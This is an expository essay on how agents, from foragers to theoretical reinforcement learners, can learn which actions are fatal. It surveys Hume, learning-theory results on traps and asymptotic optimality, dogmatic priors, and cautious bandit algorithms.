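# Learning which actions are fatal: what a lone agent can find out, and what only others' failures can teach

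## Why death cannot be learned from one's own experience

Trial and error is the most familiar way of learning. An agent (a person, an animal, or a computer program that chooses actions) tries something, notes how it turned out, and acts differently next time. This works only if the agent survives the attempt, so an agent cannot use it to learn to avoid an action that kills whoever tries it. How an agent could otherwise find out about such actions is a question for both epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge) and learning theory (the mathematical study of how well a learner can do with the information it gets).

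A *fatal hazard* is an action or situation that destroys an agent or permanently ends its ability to act and learn. This includes burning out every motor in a robot, which can then no longer act or learn from acting. *Individual learning* is learning from the outcomes of one's own actions, and *social learning* is learning from what other agents do, suffer or report.

Suppose an agent that can learn only from its own experience bites into an unfamiliar berry. If it lives, it learns that this berry did not kill it this time. If it dies, it learns nothing it can use. The history it can learn from therefore never includes its own death, even in a world full of deadly berries. A lone agent can learn that an action is safe by taking it, but can never learn that an action is fatal this way.

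Someone dying of a slow poison may work out what is killing them over several hours, but they can't use the knowledge in any later choice. It can only help other people, if they pass it on. An agent can learn from a *near miss*, an event it notices that could have killed it but didn't. For example, an agent that falls ill from eating a berry and recovers has evidence about that kind of berry. Learning from experience is hardest with hazards that have no mild form.

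In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, David Hume (1748) argued that we can learn an unfamiliar object's effects only from experience, not from its appearance. Adam, newly created and with perfect reason, could not have told by looking at clear, running water that he might drown in it, or from the glow of a fire that it burns people to death. But both effects are lethal, so if Adam learned about drowning by drowning, he would not survive to use the knowledge. When Hume describes a creature that does learn about harm, it survives the harm. A child touches a candle flame, feels pain, and keeps away from candles afterwards.

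### A comment from 2008

The puzzle about death appeared briefly in December 2008, in the comments under Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). The post only listed positions from the end of a long online debate between Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. The debate was published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The commenter, whom Yudkowsky addressed as Will, was worried about "singletons", agents so dominant that they have no peers.

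The commenter held that knowledge of what can destroy an agent is hard to acquire, and that the agent needs some of it before it starts. The usual example was an inborn fear of snakes. Primates without it would have experimented with snakes as they do with stones and twigs, and died. An agent without such knowledge may enter an unsafe region no matter how much processing power it has or how correctly it uses its past data. An agent in a society can at least see what destroys others like it, though learning this is still hard.

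The commenter was thinking partly of physics experiments. A model predicts that an experiment is harmless, but people run the experiment because they don't quite trust the model under those conditions, so the prediction is least reliable when the agent relies on it. An agent might also alter its own workings because of a wrong model and end up in a state it cannot recover from, without any obvious error to warn it.

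Yudkowsky replied that the example holds for every kind of agent, alone or in company. This is right for whoever takes the first bite. The commenter answered that if one agent in a group tries a self-modification and it goes badly, the others can learn from the mistake, or, at worst, the descendants of the curious lose out to the descendants of those who instinctively held back. The commenter added that this was never a claim that agents in company can foresee the danger, and allowed that company helps less with physics experiments, where much depends on how widely the agents have spread and how far the destruction reaches. The benefit of company therefore depends on how many agents survive the mistake, and even a large group gains nothing if the destruction reaches all of them.

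The comment offers no proof, and its claim about processing power is more doubtful than the rest. An agent with a good theory of chemistry might work out that a berry is poisonous without tasting it. Hume's partial answer was that geometry and abstract reasoning help people apply a law of nature to a new case, but that they had to discover the law itself by experience. So calculation can perhaps identify a hazard that nobody has tried, provided that survivable experience has already supplied the laws.

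### What an agent can have beforehand

*Prior knowledge* is whatever an agent has before any experience of its own. The term covers innate tendencies, supplied facts, and assumptions, which are easy to confuse with one another.

The snake case illustrates innate tendencies. Johnson (2013) describes evolved biases that reduce the harm from mistakes over time. A creature that jumps away from ten sticks for every snake makes many mistakes, but all of them are minor. Whether primates are born afraid of snakes is less settled than the 2008 comment assumed. Jarrett (2008), in *More evidence that fear of snakes is hard-wired*, reported experiments with pre-school children that the researchers took as support for an inborn fear. Why Evolution Is True's *Are primates hard wired to be scared of snakes* (2013) reviewed recordings from 91 neurons in the pulvinar, a part of the brain that handles visual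 information, in monkeys that had grown up in captivity and never encountered a snake. Of these neurons, 37 responded more to pictures of snakes, 26 to angry faces, 17 to hands and 11 to shapes, which the post describes as weak support. A milder possibility is *preparedness*, an inherited tendency to avoid or approach certain things or to learn about them quickly. Even a fully inborn fear would have evolved through the deaths of creatures that lacked it.

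Supplied facts, such as a parent's warning or a label on a bottle, are simpler and easier to notice than assumptions. The main assumption is that similar things have similar effects, which Hume took to be the sum of everything people conclude from experience. He argued that experience cannot prove it, because every argument from experience already relies on it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the idea a mathematical form, "local generalization". The paper defines a distance between situations, and what the agent knows about one situation carries over to another less reliably as the distance grows. Without some assumption like this, a death from one red berry would have no bearing on the next red berry. An agent that relies on it can still go wrong, since things that look alike may differ inside. Hume's example was eggs, which look the same but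 don't all taste the same.

### Traps, and worlds without them

In learning theory, a *trap* is an inescapable state with poor outcomes, and death is the clearest example. In an *ergodic environment*, the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error. *Trial without Error* (2017) notes that researchers who train programs on Atari video games do not mind if a program dies millions of times before mastering a game. The program keeps learning after each of these deaths, so they are poor models of a death that ends the agent's experience.

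The word "ergodic" has a second, related meaning, which *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) presents alongside the first. A process of rewards is ergodic if the average along one endless life equals the average over endlessly many lives at a single moment. In the paper's example, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher average per trip, about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually, and its expected lifetime earnings are about 8,900 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

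The two meanings can give different answers. Baumann and colleagues also describe a gambler who repeatedly stakes everything on a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The average wealth across many gamblers grows by 5% a round, while the typical gambler's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round. An average over many lives can therefore mislead an individual even when no single toss is fatal. Death makes the problem worse, because a single bad trip is enough to end a life.

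Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, write the chance that an agent exploring without help is still free after t steps as the product (1 − ε₀)(1 − ε₁) … (1 − εₜ₋₁), where each ε is the risk of entering a trap at that step. If the risk never falls below some fixed amount, the product goes to zero. At a risk of 1% a step, the chance is 37% after a hundred steps and about 0.004% after a thousand. It stays above some positive level only if the risks shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, and an agent that does not know where the danger lies has no obvious way to achieve this except to stop exploring.

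Their experiments with simulated robots support this. A robot arm learned to move objects around a table while the experimenters moved the targets closer and closer to the edge. Without resets, the share of trials that ended with an object out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95. With regular resets, it stayed at zero. It also stayed at zero without resets when the experimenters added a shelf to catch falling objects, although objects left the table just as often, so irreversibility caused the collapse, not the difficulty of the task. A reset is outside help, because somebody puts the object back. In another task, a program that plans with a learned model eventually found a way past a similar trap, but it still ran into the trap while exploring.

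### What a lone agent can do, and what others can add

An agent on its own can try an action, calculate its effects, or analyse the data it already has. Analysis seems the least dangerous, but the data have the gap already described. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines this problem for an artificial agent whose designers assume that it runs for ever. If someone switches the agent off and on again a few times, it can infer from its history that its experience has jumps, as a person does after a coma. But it cannot infer from those jumps that there might be a last one, because to reason about permanent termination it must already have some belief in termination.

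People have a similar difficulty. Those who live on flood plains, for example, can remember only the floods they survived. *Cognitive biases* cites a 1962 study by Kates in which they appeared to treat the floods they had recently experienced as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about.

An agent can learn about fatal actions from others by seeing one die, watching how survivors behave, or receiving a report. Seeing a death is the most direct way, but it may not reveal the cause. In the toy world of *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), an agent can enter a region from which every path leads to death, then wander for a random number of steps before it dies. Someone who saw only the end would blame the wrong move. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) addresses the same problem, but aims only to avoid repeating a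 catastrophic mistake, so it assumes the learner survives the first one. It adds that an action may be catastrophic only sometimes, which makes the cause even harder to find, and gives the example of experts who trace the causes of aviation accidents. Ideally, those experts would find a rule that covers a whole family of mistakes.

Survivors' behaviour is easier to observe than deaths, but harder to interpret. A newcomer who sees foragers pick one berry and leave another can copy them without knowing their reasons, and may avoid a harmless berry for life. A report can include the reasons and can warn the listener before they see anyone else die, but it can also be false. In learning theory, the reporter is often a *mentor*, an agent that the learner can ask what to do instead of trying a dangerous action.

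### Ten kinds of berry

Suppose ten equally unfamiliar kinds of berry grow in a forest, and three of them kill at the first taste. A lone taster who picks a kind at random survives with probability 7/10, or 0.70. The chance of surviving two different kinds is 7/10 × 6/9, about 0.47, and for three kinds it is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8, about 0.29. One taster in 120 gets through all seven harmless kinds. That taster's experience, if anything, suggests that an eighth kind would be safe, but it is certain to kill. If the taster had been told at the start that exactly three kinds were deadly, they could identify those three after surviving the other seven, without tasting them.

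The taster could also leave the berries alone and eat something known to be safe. Learning theorists call this *abstaining*. A taster who abstains stays alive but learns nothing about the berries.

A hundred people in the same forest could taste one kind at a time and share every outcome. After ten tastings they would know which kinds are fatal. Three people would have died, and 97 would be left to use the knowledge. If all hundred tasted at once, ten to each kind, thirty would die and the group would learn no more. The three who die when people taste one at a time still learn nothing, so the asymmetry holds for each of them just as it does for the lone taster.

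If the bad berries kill only half the time, a death still shows that a kind is deadly (provided nothing else in the forest kills people), but survival no longer shows that a kind is safe. A lone taster who tries all ten kinds once survives with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight. Every such survivor has had ten harmless tastings and has wrongly concluded that the three deadly kinds are safe. When bad berries always killed, a lone taster could at least learn which kinds were safe, but now even that can't be learned reliably from one's own experience.

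Survivors can honestly pass on the mistaken belief that a deadly berry is safe. Suppose a hundred people eat separately, ten to each of ten kinds of berry, and about fifteen die. A newcomer who questions the 85 survivors hears 85 truthful accounts of eating a berry and coming to no harm, about fifteen of which concern deadly kinds. Fewer people report eating the deadly kinds, around five each instead of ten, but the newcomer can't recognize this as a sign of danger without knowing how many people ate each kind, and therefore how many died.

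A group that does count deaths can fix this problem. It gives each kind up to ten tastings, with a new taster each time, and drops the kind at the first death. A hundred people are always enough, at most three of them die, and the chance of identifying all three bad kinds is about 99.7%. A lone taster following the same procedure would have to take every test personally, and would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten tastes of a bad kind.

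### What different kinds of evidence can settle

The berry calculation is a small theorem. Its numbers follow from its assumptions, so observing a forest can show whether the assumptions hold there but cannot refute the calculation. Larger theorems about learners work the same way. They can prove that no possible method will succeed in a whole class of environments, but they cannot establish that anyone lives in one. Statistical arguments about survival determine how much a run of safe outcomes should change a belief, given a model of how the run came about and who was left to record it, but they cannot supply that model.

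Historical cases in which people calculated a danger before risking it can show that calculation sometimes works, but they are poor evidence of how often it works. This is because a fatal miscalculation may leave nobody to report it, and a harmless outcome does not prove that the calculation was right.

In simulated populations, researchers can watch inborn caution spread or copying become advantageous over thousands of generations, but they choose the death rate and the drawbacks of learning, and other choices might reverse the result. Controlled experiments study real animals and people, and can isolate what one learns from watching another. Experimenters usually cannot let their subjects die, however, so they use a shock or a bad taste instead and have to infer how the results apply to fatal hazards. Field records cover real deaths, but the hazards were not assigned at random, and many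 deaths go unrecorded. If a community has always avoided some plant, the habit may have begun with a poisoning, or with a mistaken belief that no one has had a good enough reason to test.

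## Theorems about a learner with no one to ask

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing in its experience indicates which is which. Benjamin Plaut and three co-authors call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) gives a harsher version, in which the good action has unlimited positive reward and the bad one unlimited negative reward.

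The example goes back at least to Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The agent's first output, 0 or 1, determines its reward for the rest of its life. In one world, 0 earns a point at every step and 1 earns nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. An agent that knew which world it was in would collect T points in a life of T steps. An agent that doesn't know, and follows a fixed rule, makes the same first choice in both worlds and so collects nothing in one of them.

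A faster computer doesn't help, because the choice can depend only on what the agent has observed, what it assumes, and any random numbers it generates, and none of these differ between the two worlds. The agent therefore picks 0 with the same probability p in both. On average it loses (1 − p)T points where 0 is right and pT points where 0 is wrong. The larger of these is at least T/2, so no way of choosing can guarantee a smaller average loss than a coin toss.

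The 2008 commenter claimed that processing power cannot keep an agent out of an unsafe region. This is strictly true in Heaven or Hell, but only because the evidence is identical in both worlds.

*Regret* is how much worse a learner does than a stated standard, such as the best policy for its world. Theorists usually want regret to be "sublinear", meaning it grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. An agent can achieve this in an ordinary *bandit problem*, a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, because it can sample a bad option and move on. But in Heaven or Hell, regret grows in proportion to T in at least one of the worlds.

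Plaut and his co-authors group the known ways around the problem by whether they assume that every error is recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that it can get outside help. A lone agent facing fatal hazards can rely only on prior knowledge.

Hutter thought the scoring was unfair because the agent lost everything for one mistake, which it made for lack of information. He suggested counting the mistake as a single wrong decision and judging the agent afterwards by the choices still open to it.

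### An agent that must try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) asked what happens to an agent that has to meet this gentler standard. At each step their agent acts, observes something and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The *value* of its behaviour is a weighted average of its future rewards, in which distant rewards count for less. A value of 1 means that the agent receives the maximum reward at every step from now on.

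An agent's gap at any moment is the difference between the best value obtainable from its present position and the value of what it will actually do. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this gap goes to zero, with probability 1, in every computable environment (one whose probabilities a computer could calculate). It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over time goes to zero, which allows occasional lapses to continue. If one option pays off two times in three and the other one time in three, the strong standard requires the chance of picking the better option to approach 1, while the weak standard requires only that the share of picks going to it approach 1.

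Under both standards, an agent in a trap counts as optimal because anything else in the same position would also do badly. This makes the standards look easy to meet.

The theorem needs one assumption, which the authors call "No Heaven": in the agent's actual world, no course of action brings its value ever closer to 1. Maximum rewards can still recur, provided they don't fill nearly all of the period the agent cares about.

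The main step is a lemma called "Try Everything". It applies to any situation that the agent can recognize and that keeps recurring, and to any fixed procedure that a computer could carry out for some number of steps. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out the procedure from that situation infinitely often.

To see why, suppose the agent keeps walking past a lever that it has pulled five times and will never pull again. Consider a jackpot world that matches the actual world exactly, except that a sixth pull brings maximum reward forever. An agent that never makes the sixth pull has the same experience in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. In the jackpot world it misses a value of 1 each time it walks past the lever, while its own value stays short of 1 because of the No Heaven assumption. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal there.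 Asymptotic optimality requires success in every computable environment, including the jackpot world, so the agent has to pull the lever a sixth time, and by the same argument a seventh, and so on. The proof extends this from single actions to longer procedures by induction on their length.

Suppose the procedure has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent whenever the agent starts it from some recurring situation. By the survival formula of Shaik and Venkataraman, the agent has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if its risks shrink fast enough. But by the lemma, the agent keeps returning to the same procedure, so its risks don't shrink and its chance of survival goes to zero.

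The theorem is that, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that after some time the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity to bring the event about with even an ε chance. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the paper calls an agent that can no longer bring it about "incapacitated". The word would be odd for a chess program, which never had the ability. But a person or an autopilot that lost every means of self-destruction would lose most ordinary abilities too. Mental hospitals, for example, treat even pens as dangerous, as the paper mentions. For weakly optimal agents, the paper proves a slightly weaker version about opportunities that recur at a steady rate.

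The theorem gives no timescale. An agent could meet the standard and still survive for a very long time, because attempts can occur "infinitely often" with enormous gaps between them. The theorem also holds for any event, so it doesn't depend on how destruction is defined.

Three agents that theorists have proved asymptotically optimal explore in different ways. One uses *Thompson sampling*, which means it picks a hypothesis about the world at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is, and acts on it for a while. BayesExp explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, and Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Cohen and colleagues show that all three end up destroyed or incapacitated, even if the No Heaven assumption is false. Leike and Hutter (2015) had already pointed out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions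 of Optimality* that BayesExp must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### Does anyone need to meet that standard?

The theorem applies only to an agent that must eventually do well in every computable environment, including worlds where the rules change for no visible reason. Most people would never worry about one such world, in which a lever pays out on the sixth pull after five disappointing ones. If the agent must do well only in worlds where levers keep working as they have before, the jackpot world is excluded and the proof no longer works.

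I think this reply is correct, and it shows that the agent's safety would come from an assumption. No experience rules out the jackpot world, because that world matches the actual one up to the pull that the agent hasn't made. An agent that ignores the jackpot world must therefore be assuming something, such as Hume's principle that similar things have similar effects.

One of the three authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he would never know and might be missing out all his life. Both his caution and his worry were justified. Someone who refuses to jump loses the guarantee of eventually doing as well as possible, but is more likely to survive.

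Cohen and colleagues write that their results apply to any agent that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. This is slightly too broad, as one of their own examples shows. An agent can give every computable environment some probability and still decide that the more outlandish ones aren't worth a risk. What leads to destruction is the guarantee of good performance in all of them. (Their own remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor.)

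### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

A *Bayesian* agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis about its world. These probabilities, called its *prior*, represent its prior knowledge. The agent updates them as it observes the world and chooses the action with the highest expected value. It explores only when what it might learn seems worth the value it gives up by exploring.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The uncertain action gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step i, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the uncertain action never becoming good, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to its becoming good at step i, so the probability that it is good from the start, at step 0, is 1/4. Each reward counts 0.9 times as much as a reward one step earlier.

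If the agent never explores, its value is 0.5. If it tries the uncertain action once at the start, it has a 1/4 chance of finding a reward of 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and returns to the safe action, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The value of trying is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore.

Suppose the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every hypothesis on which the action became good by then. The probability that it never becomes good is now 102/103. Another try is worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1, or about 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 from playing safe, so the agent permanently stops exploring. This may be a mistake, since the action could become good at step 150, but it is the best choice given the agent's beliefs.

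In this example, the agent loses only one payment if a try fails. If we change the example so that a failed try kills the agent, the first try is worth only 0.25 and the agent won't make it. Waiting doesn't help. By step t the chance that the uncertain action has become good is 1/2 × (1 − 1/(t + 2)), which never reaches 1/2, so the safe action always looks better and the agent never tries the uncertain one. If its prior had given a 60% chance that the action was good from the start and a 40% chance that it never would be, the agent would have tried it at once and died with probability 0.4. The agent can't tell these cases apart while playing safe, so when a mistake is fatal, its prior determines whether it tries the action.

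### Priors that an agent cannot learn its way out of

Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that, because of traps, no learner can achieve sublinear regret across even a finite list of possible environments without further assumptions about them. It also states that no algorithm is guaranteed to avoid traps in an arbitrary environment.

We can put the same point in terms of priors. A prior is *learnable* if some policy makes the expected regret per step, averaged over the prior, shrink to zero as the agent's life gets longer. If an agent in Heaven or Hell is 90% sure that action A is the good one, its best policy is to take A, which leaves a 10% chance of losing everything. Its expected regret is then 0.1 per step however long it lives, so the prior is unlearnable even though the agent has done as well as it could.

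Some priors that contain traps are still learnable. Suppose the agent knows that a reagent turns blue on poisonous berries and stays clear on the rest. It can test both berries before eating either, and the time this takes matters less and less over a long life. The trap remains, but the agent can identify it safely. The agent must also know beforehand that the test is harmless and reliable. If it had to check the reagent by eating the berries that stayed clear, it would again risk being poisoned to learn which berries are safe.

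A prior can leave an agent exposed to a danger it cannot investigate. Leike and Hutter show that a prior can also make an agent avoid harmless actions forever. They study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which gives some probability to every computable environment and maximizes expected reward. Different priors fit this description because the probabilities depend on the programming language used to describe the environments.

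Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior* for any policy that a computer could carry out, such as "do nothing". They define a punishing world that looks ordinary while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The dogmatic prior mixes this world with an ordinary universal prior in the ratio of 1 to some small number ε.

While the agent obeys, the punishing world and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so the probability of the punishing world stays at 1/(1 + ε) however long the agent lives. Deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so the agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects the policy to be worth more than ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that disobedience means ruin, and it will keep obeying even if it expects only slightly more than one hundredth of the maximum reward.

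Leike and Hutter describe a version in which the task is to predict the next bit of a sequence. The agent can settle on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. In a bandit problem, it can stick forever with any option that gives some reward. It may predict the results of its own actions almost perfectly, because it learns about the parts of the world it visits, but it never visits the others.

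The result holds for Bayesian learners generally, with some exceptions. It does not apply in ergodic environments if the agent looks ever further ahead, because no threat of permanent ruin is credible there. It also does not apply to an agent that cares only about the next step, because the threat of permanent ruin cannot deter it. Neither exception covers an agent that cares about its future in a world that may contain traps.

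Leike and Hutter acknowledge that dogmatic priors are unnatural, but it is hard to find a general test for a natural prior. They consider requiring the programming language behind the prior to be easy to translate into a reference language, but then someone has to choose the reference language. The unnaturalness of these priors also matters less for people and animals than for AIXI, because beliefs of the same form can arise without anyone deliberately constructing them, such as a community's mistaken taboo on a harmless plant.

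The usual remedy for a bad prior is more exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the dogmatic-prior result and recommends adding an exploration method such as Thompson sampling. But Thompson sampling is one of the methods that lead to destruction or incapacity in Cohen and colleagues' theorem. An agent that explores enough to overcome any false belief that an action is dangerous also explores enough to encounter any real danger still within its reach.

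So far I have assumed that the agent can compute without limit. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike considers a choice between a safe action that pays 1/2 forever and a risky one that pays 1 forever if the answer to a mathematical question is yes. If the answer is no, the risky action leads to the environment eventually ending. The question can be one that no program answers correctly in every case, such as whether a given program ever halts. Leike uses this to prove that, for some versions of AIXI, no computer can choose actions that are even close to optimal. The agent's beliefs determine which action is better, but the agent can't work out which one it is.

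### Learning by abstaining

Liaw and Plaut ask what a lone agent can achieve if it is always allowed to do nothing. In each round, the agent sees a list of n measurements (the input) and either abstains or *commits*, which means following a policy it already has. If it abstains, its reward is 0 and it learns nothing. If it commits, its reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit.

A forager knows one edible berry and meets others that differ from it in size and colour. The familiar berry is at the origin, where both differences are zero, and every new berry is some distance away. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing is beneficial at the origin. They also assume that if two inputs are a distance d apart, the rewards for committing to them differ by at most L × d, where L is a fixed number (a Lipschitz condition). A berry very similar to the familiar one can therefore be at most slightly worse,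 but a very different one may be disastrous.

The first theorem shows that caution is necessary. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − L × the input's distance from the origin, and the inputs come from a distribution in which that distance has an infinite average. An agent that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret from that round alone. Many standard bandit algorithms do this because they start by trying every option once. Expected regret is still infinite if the agent commits with a fixed positive probability or waits a fixed number of rounds before committing. If the average distance is finite, the expected loss from a first careless try is also finite, although it can still be enormous.

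The other theorem shows the limits of caution. The agent plays T rounds, and every input lies at distance T from the origin. A coin toss decides between two reward functions. Under the first, committing gives a reward of 1 everywhere. Under the second, it gives 1 − L × distance from the origin, which is 1 − LT for every input the agent will see. Both functions are smooth and give a reward of 1 at the origin, so prior knowledge does not favour either.

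If the agent ever commits, there is a one-half chance that the harsh function applies and the first commitment loses LT − 1 points. If it never commits, there is a one-half chance that the kind function applies and it misses T points. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, an agent that commits loses at least 499.5 points on average, and one that never commits loses 500. No method can guarantee sublinear regret here. This is the Heaven or Hell problem with an added option to abstain, which lets the agent avoid hell, but the agent has no safe way to learn whether committing would have led to heaven.

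Between these extremes, careful learning is possible. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works as follows.

1. It draws a trusted region around the origin, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of T. Outside this region it always abstains.
2. It divides the region into small cubes, each with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)). Because rewards are smooth, all inputs in a cube have similar rewards.
3. For each cube it records the average reward from committing there, with a margin of error that narrows as it gathers more results.
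4. If even the most favourable reading of the results for a cube is negative, it abstains there from then on. Otherwise it commits and records the outcome.

The algorithm treats an uncertain input as safe if it lies within a certain radius and as unsafe if it lies farther away. With a million rounds the radius is about 14, so if L = 1 no single mistake can lose much more than 14 points. That loss is small over a million rounds, and risking it lets the algorithm learn about the whole cube.

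Liaw and Plaut prove that, up to a constant factor, the expected regret is at most (L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1), plus T times the chance that an input falls outside the radius, where σ² measures how noisy the rewards are. For any fixed distribution of inputs, this bound is sublinear in T, so the average loss per round goes to zero. To my knowledge, few results give such a strong guarantee for an agent with no mentor and no chance of rescue.

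The guarantee is useful mainly in the very long run. The exponent on T is 3/4 for two measurements and 11/12 for ten, so with many measurements the bound is close to linear. An agent that always abstained would lose at most T. If we set the unknown constants to 1, even the first part of the bound for two measurements falls below T only after about 10^20 rounds. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it beats abstaining over a short life.

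A deeper limitation is that the agent in the model never dies. After losing 14 points, it is still there in the next round to record the loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is unconditionally irreparable, because any finite loss becomes negligible over enough further rounds. They suggest studying inescapable traps as an alternative. The model fits a forager for whom berries similar to the familiar kind range from nourishing to mildly sickening, and only less similar ones are deadly. If a deadly berry looked almost exactly like the familiar one, the smoothness assumption would fail and the forager would eat it.

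### The trap bandit

Another approach is to plan for the worst. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that does not assign probabilities to some questions. The theory behind it, *infra-Bayesianism*, separates uncertainty to which an agent can reasonably assign odds from uncertainty for which it has no basis for any odds. Where it has no basis for odds, the agent judges each action by its result in the worst world it considers possible.

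The experiment was a bandit problem with two options, or "arms". One arm gave a point 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time, and the agents did not know which was which. Some worlds were safe, but in risky worlds the better arm was also a trap that occasionally lost the agent 1,000 points. The agents knew that a world could be either safe or risky.

The researchers compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that began with a definite probability of being in a risky world. Some had the correct probability, and others believed that 1% of worlds were risky when the true figure was 99%. A "greedy" agent always took the action with the highest expected reward, and the rest used Thompson sampling.

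| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy, correct prior | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, correct prior | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Greedy, wrong prior | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, wrong prior | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |
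| 1% | Thompson sampling, correct prior | 1.5% | 1.6 |

With a correct prior, the greedy Bayesian agent avoided catastrophe as well as the infra-Bayesian agent, which plans for the worst. When the prior was badly wrong, nearly two-thirds of the greedy agent's runs ended in catastrophe. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't need a correct prior, but its median regret in mostly safe worlds was about a hundred times that of the greedy agent.

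Judging by the numbers, each run lasted about 100 rounds, and the trap went off on about one pull in a hundred. In a safe world, the poorer arm earns 0.4 points less per round, or 40 points less over 100 rounds. A regret of 39.6 therefore means that the infra-Bayesian agent spent almost the whole run on the poorer arm. Because it avoided the suspect arm, it missed the evidence that the arm was harmless, much as an agent with a dogmatic prior does.

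In a risky world, each pull of the trapped arm adds an average of 9.6 points of regret, so the misinformed greedy agent's median regret corresponds to about 63 pulls. A hazard with a one-in-a-hundred chance of striking on each pull has a median wait of about 69 pulls, so these agents seem to have changed their behaviour only after the catastrophe. They were able to change because the catastrophe took away points but left them running.

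On these figures, avoiding the better arm improves the average result only if more than about 4% of worlds are risky. At that share, the 0.4 points lost in each safe world balance the 9.6 saved in each risky one. An agent that refuses to estimate the share of risky worlds can't tell whether avoiding the arm improves its average. But the average may be the wrong thing to care about for an agent with only one life.

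### What these agents know before they start

None of the successful agents discovered a fatal hazard from nothing. Before its first action, each already had a good deal of information:

- The Bayesian agent that rightly stops exploring knows that the safe action always pays 1/2 and that the uncertain one pays either 0 or 1. It also has definite odds on when the uncertain action will become good.
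- The berry-tester with the reagent knows that the test is harmless, and that its colours reliably separate poisonous berries from the rest.
- Liaw and Plaut's agent knows that abstaining is safe, that its existing policy works on familiar inputs, and how fast rewards can worsen with distance (the number L). It also knows how noisy the rewards are and roughly how long it will run, and it relies on the inputs always coming from the same distribution.
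- Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent knows that a trap, if there is one, lies under the better-paying arm. This is why ordinary payoffs can tell it which arm to fear, usually before the trap goes off.

Each of these learners has at least one option that it knows will not destroy it. A lone agent could sometimes learn that much by luck, if it tried something unfamiliar, survived, and lived in a world where what was safe once stays safe. It could not learn in the same way how smooth the rewards are, whether the reagent is reliable, or where the trap is. These facts all connect what the agent can safely observe with what it can't. To check such a connection where it matters most, the agent would have to take the action that might kill it.

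## What a record of survival can show

An agent that has taken a dangerous action many times has a record that contains only survivals. Statisticians have simple rules for estimating the risk of an event that hasn't happened yet, and a lone agent can use them to work out how large its risk might still be.

### Counting survivals

Suppose each trial of an action has the same unknown chance p of killing the agent, whatever happened in earlier trials. The agent then survives n trials with probability (1 − p)^n.

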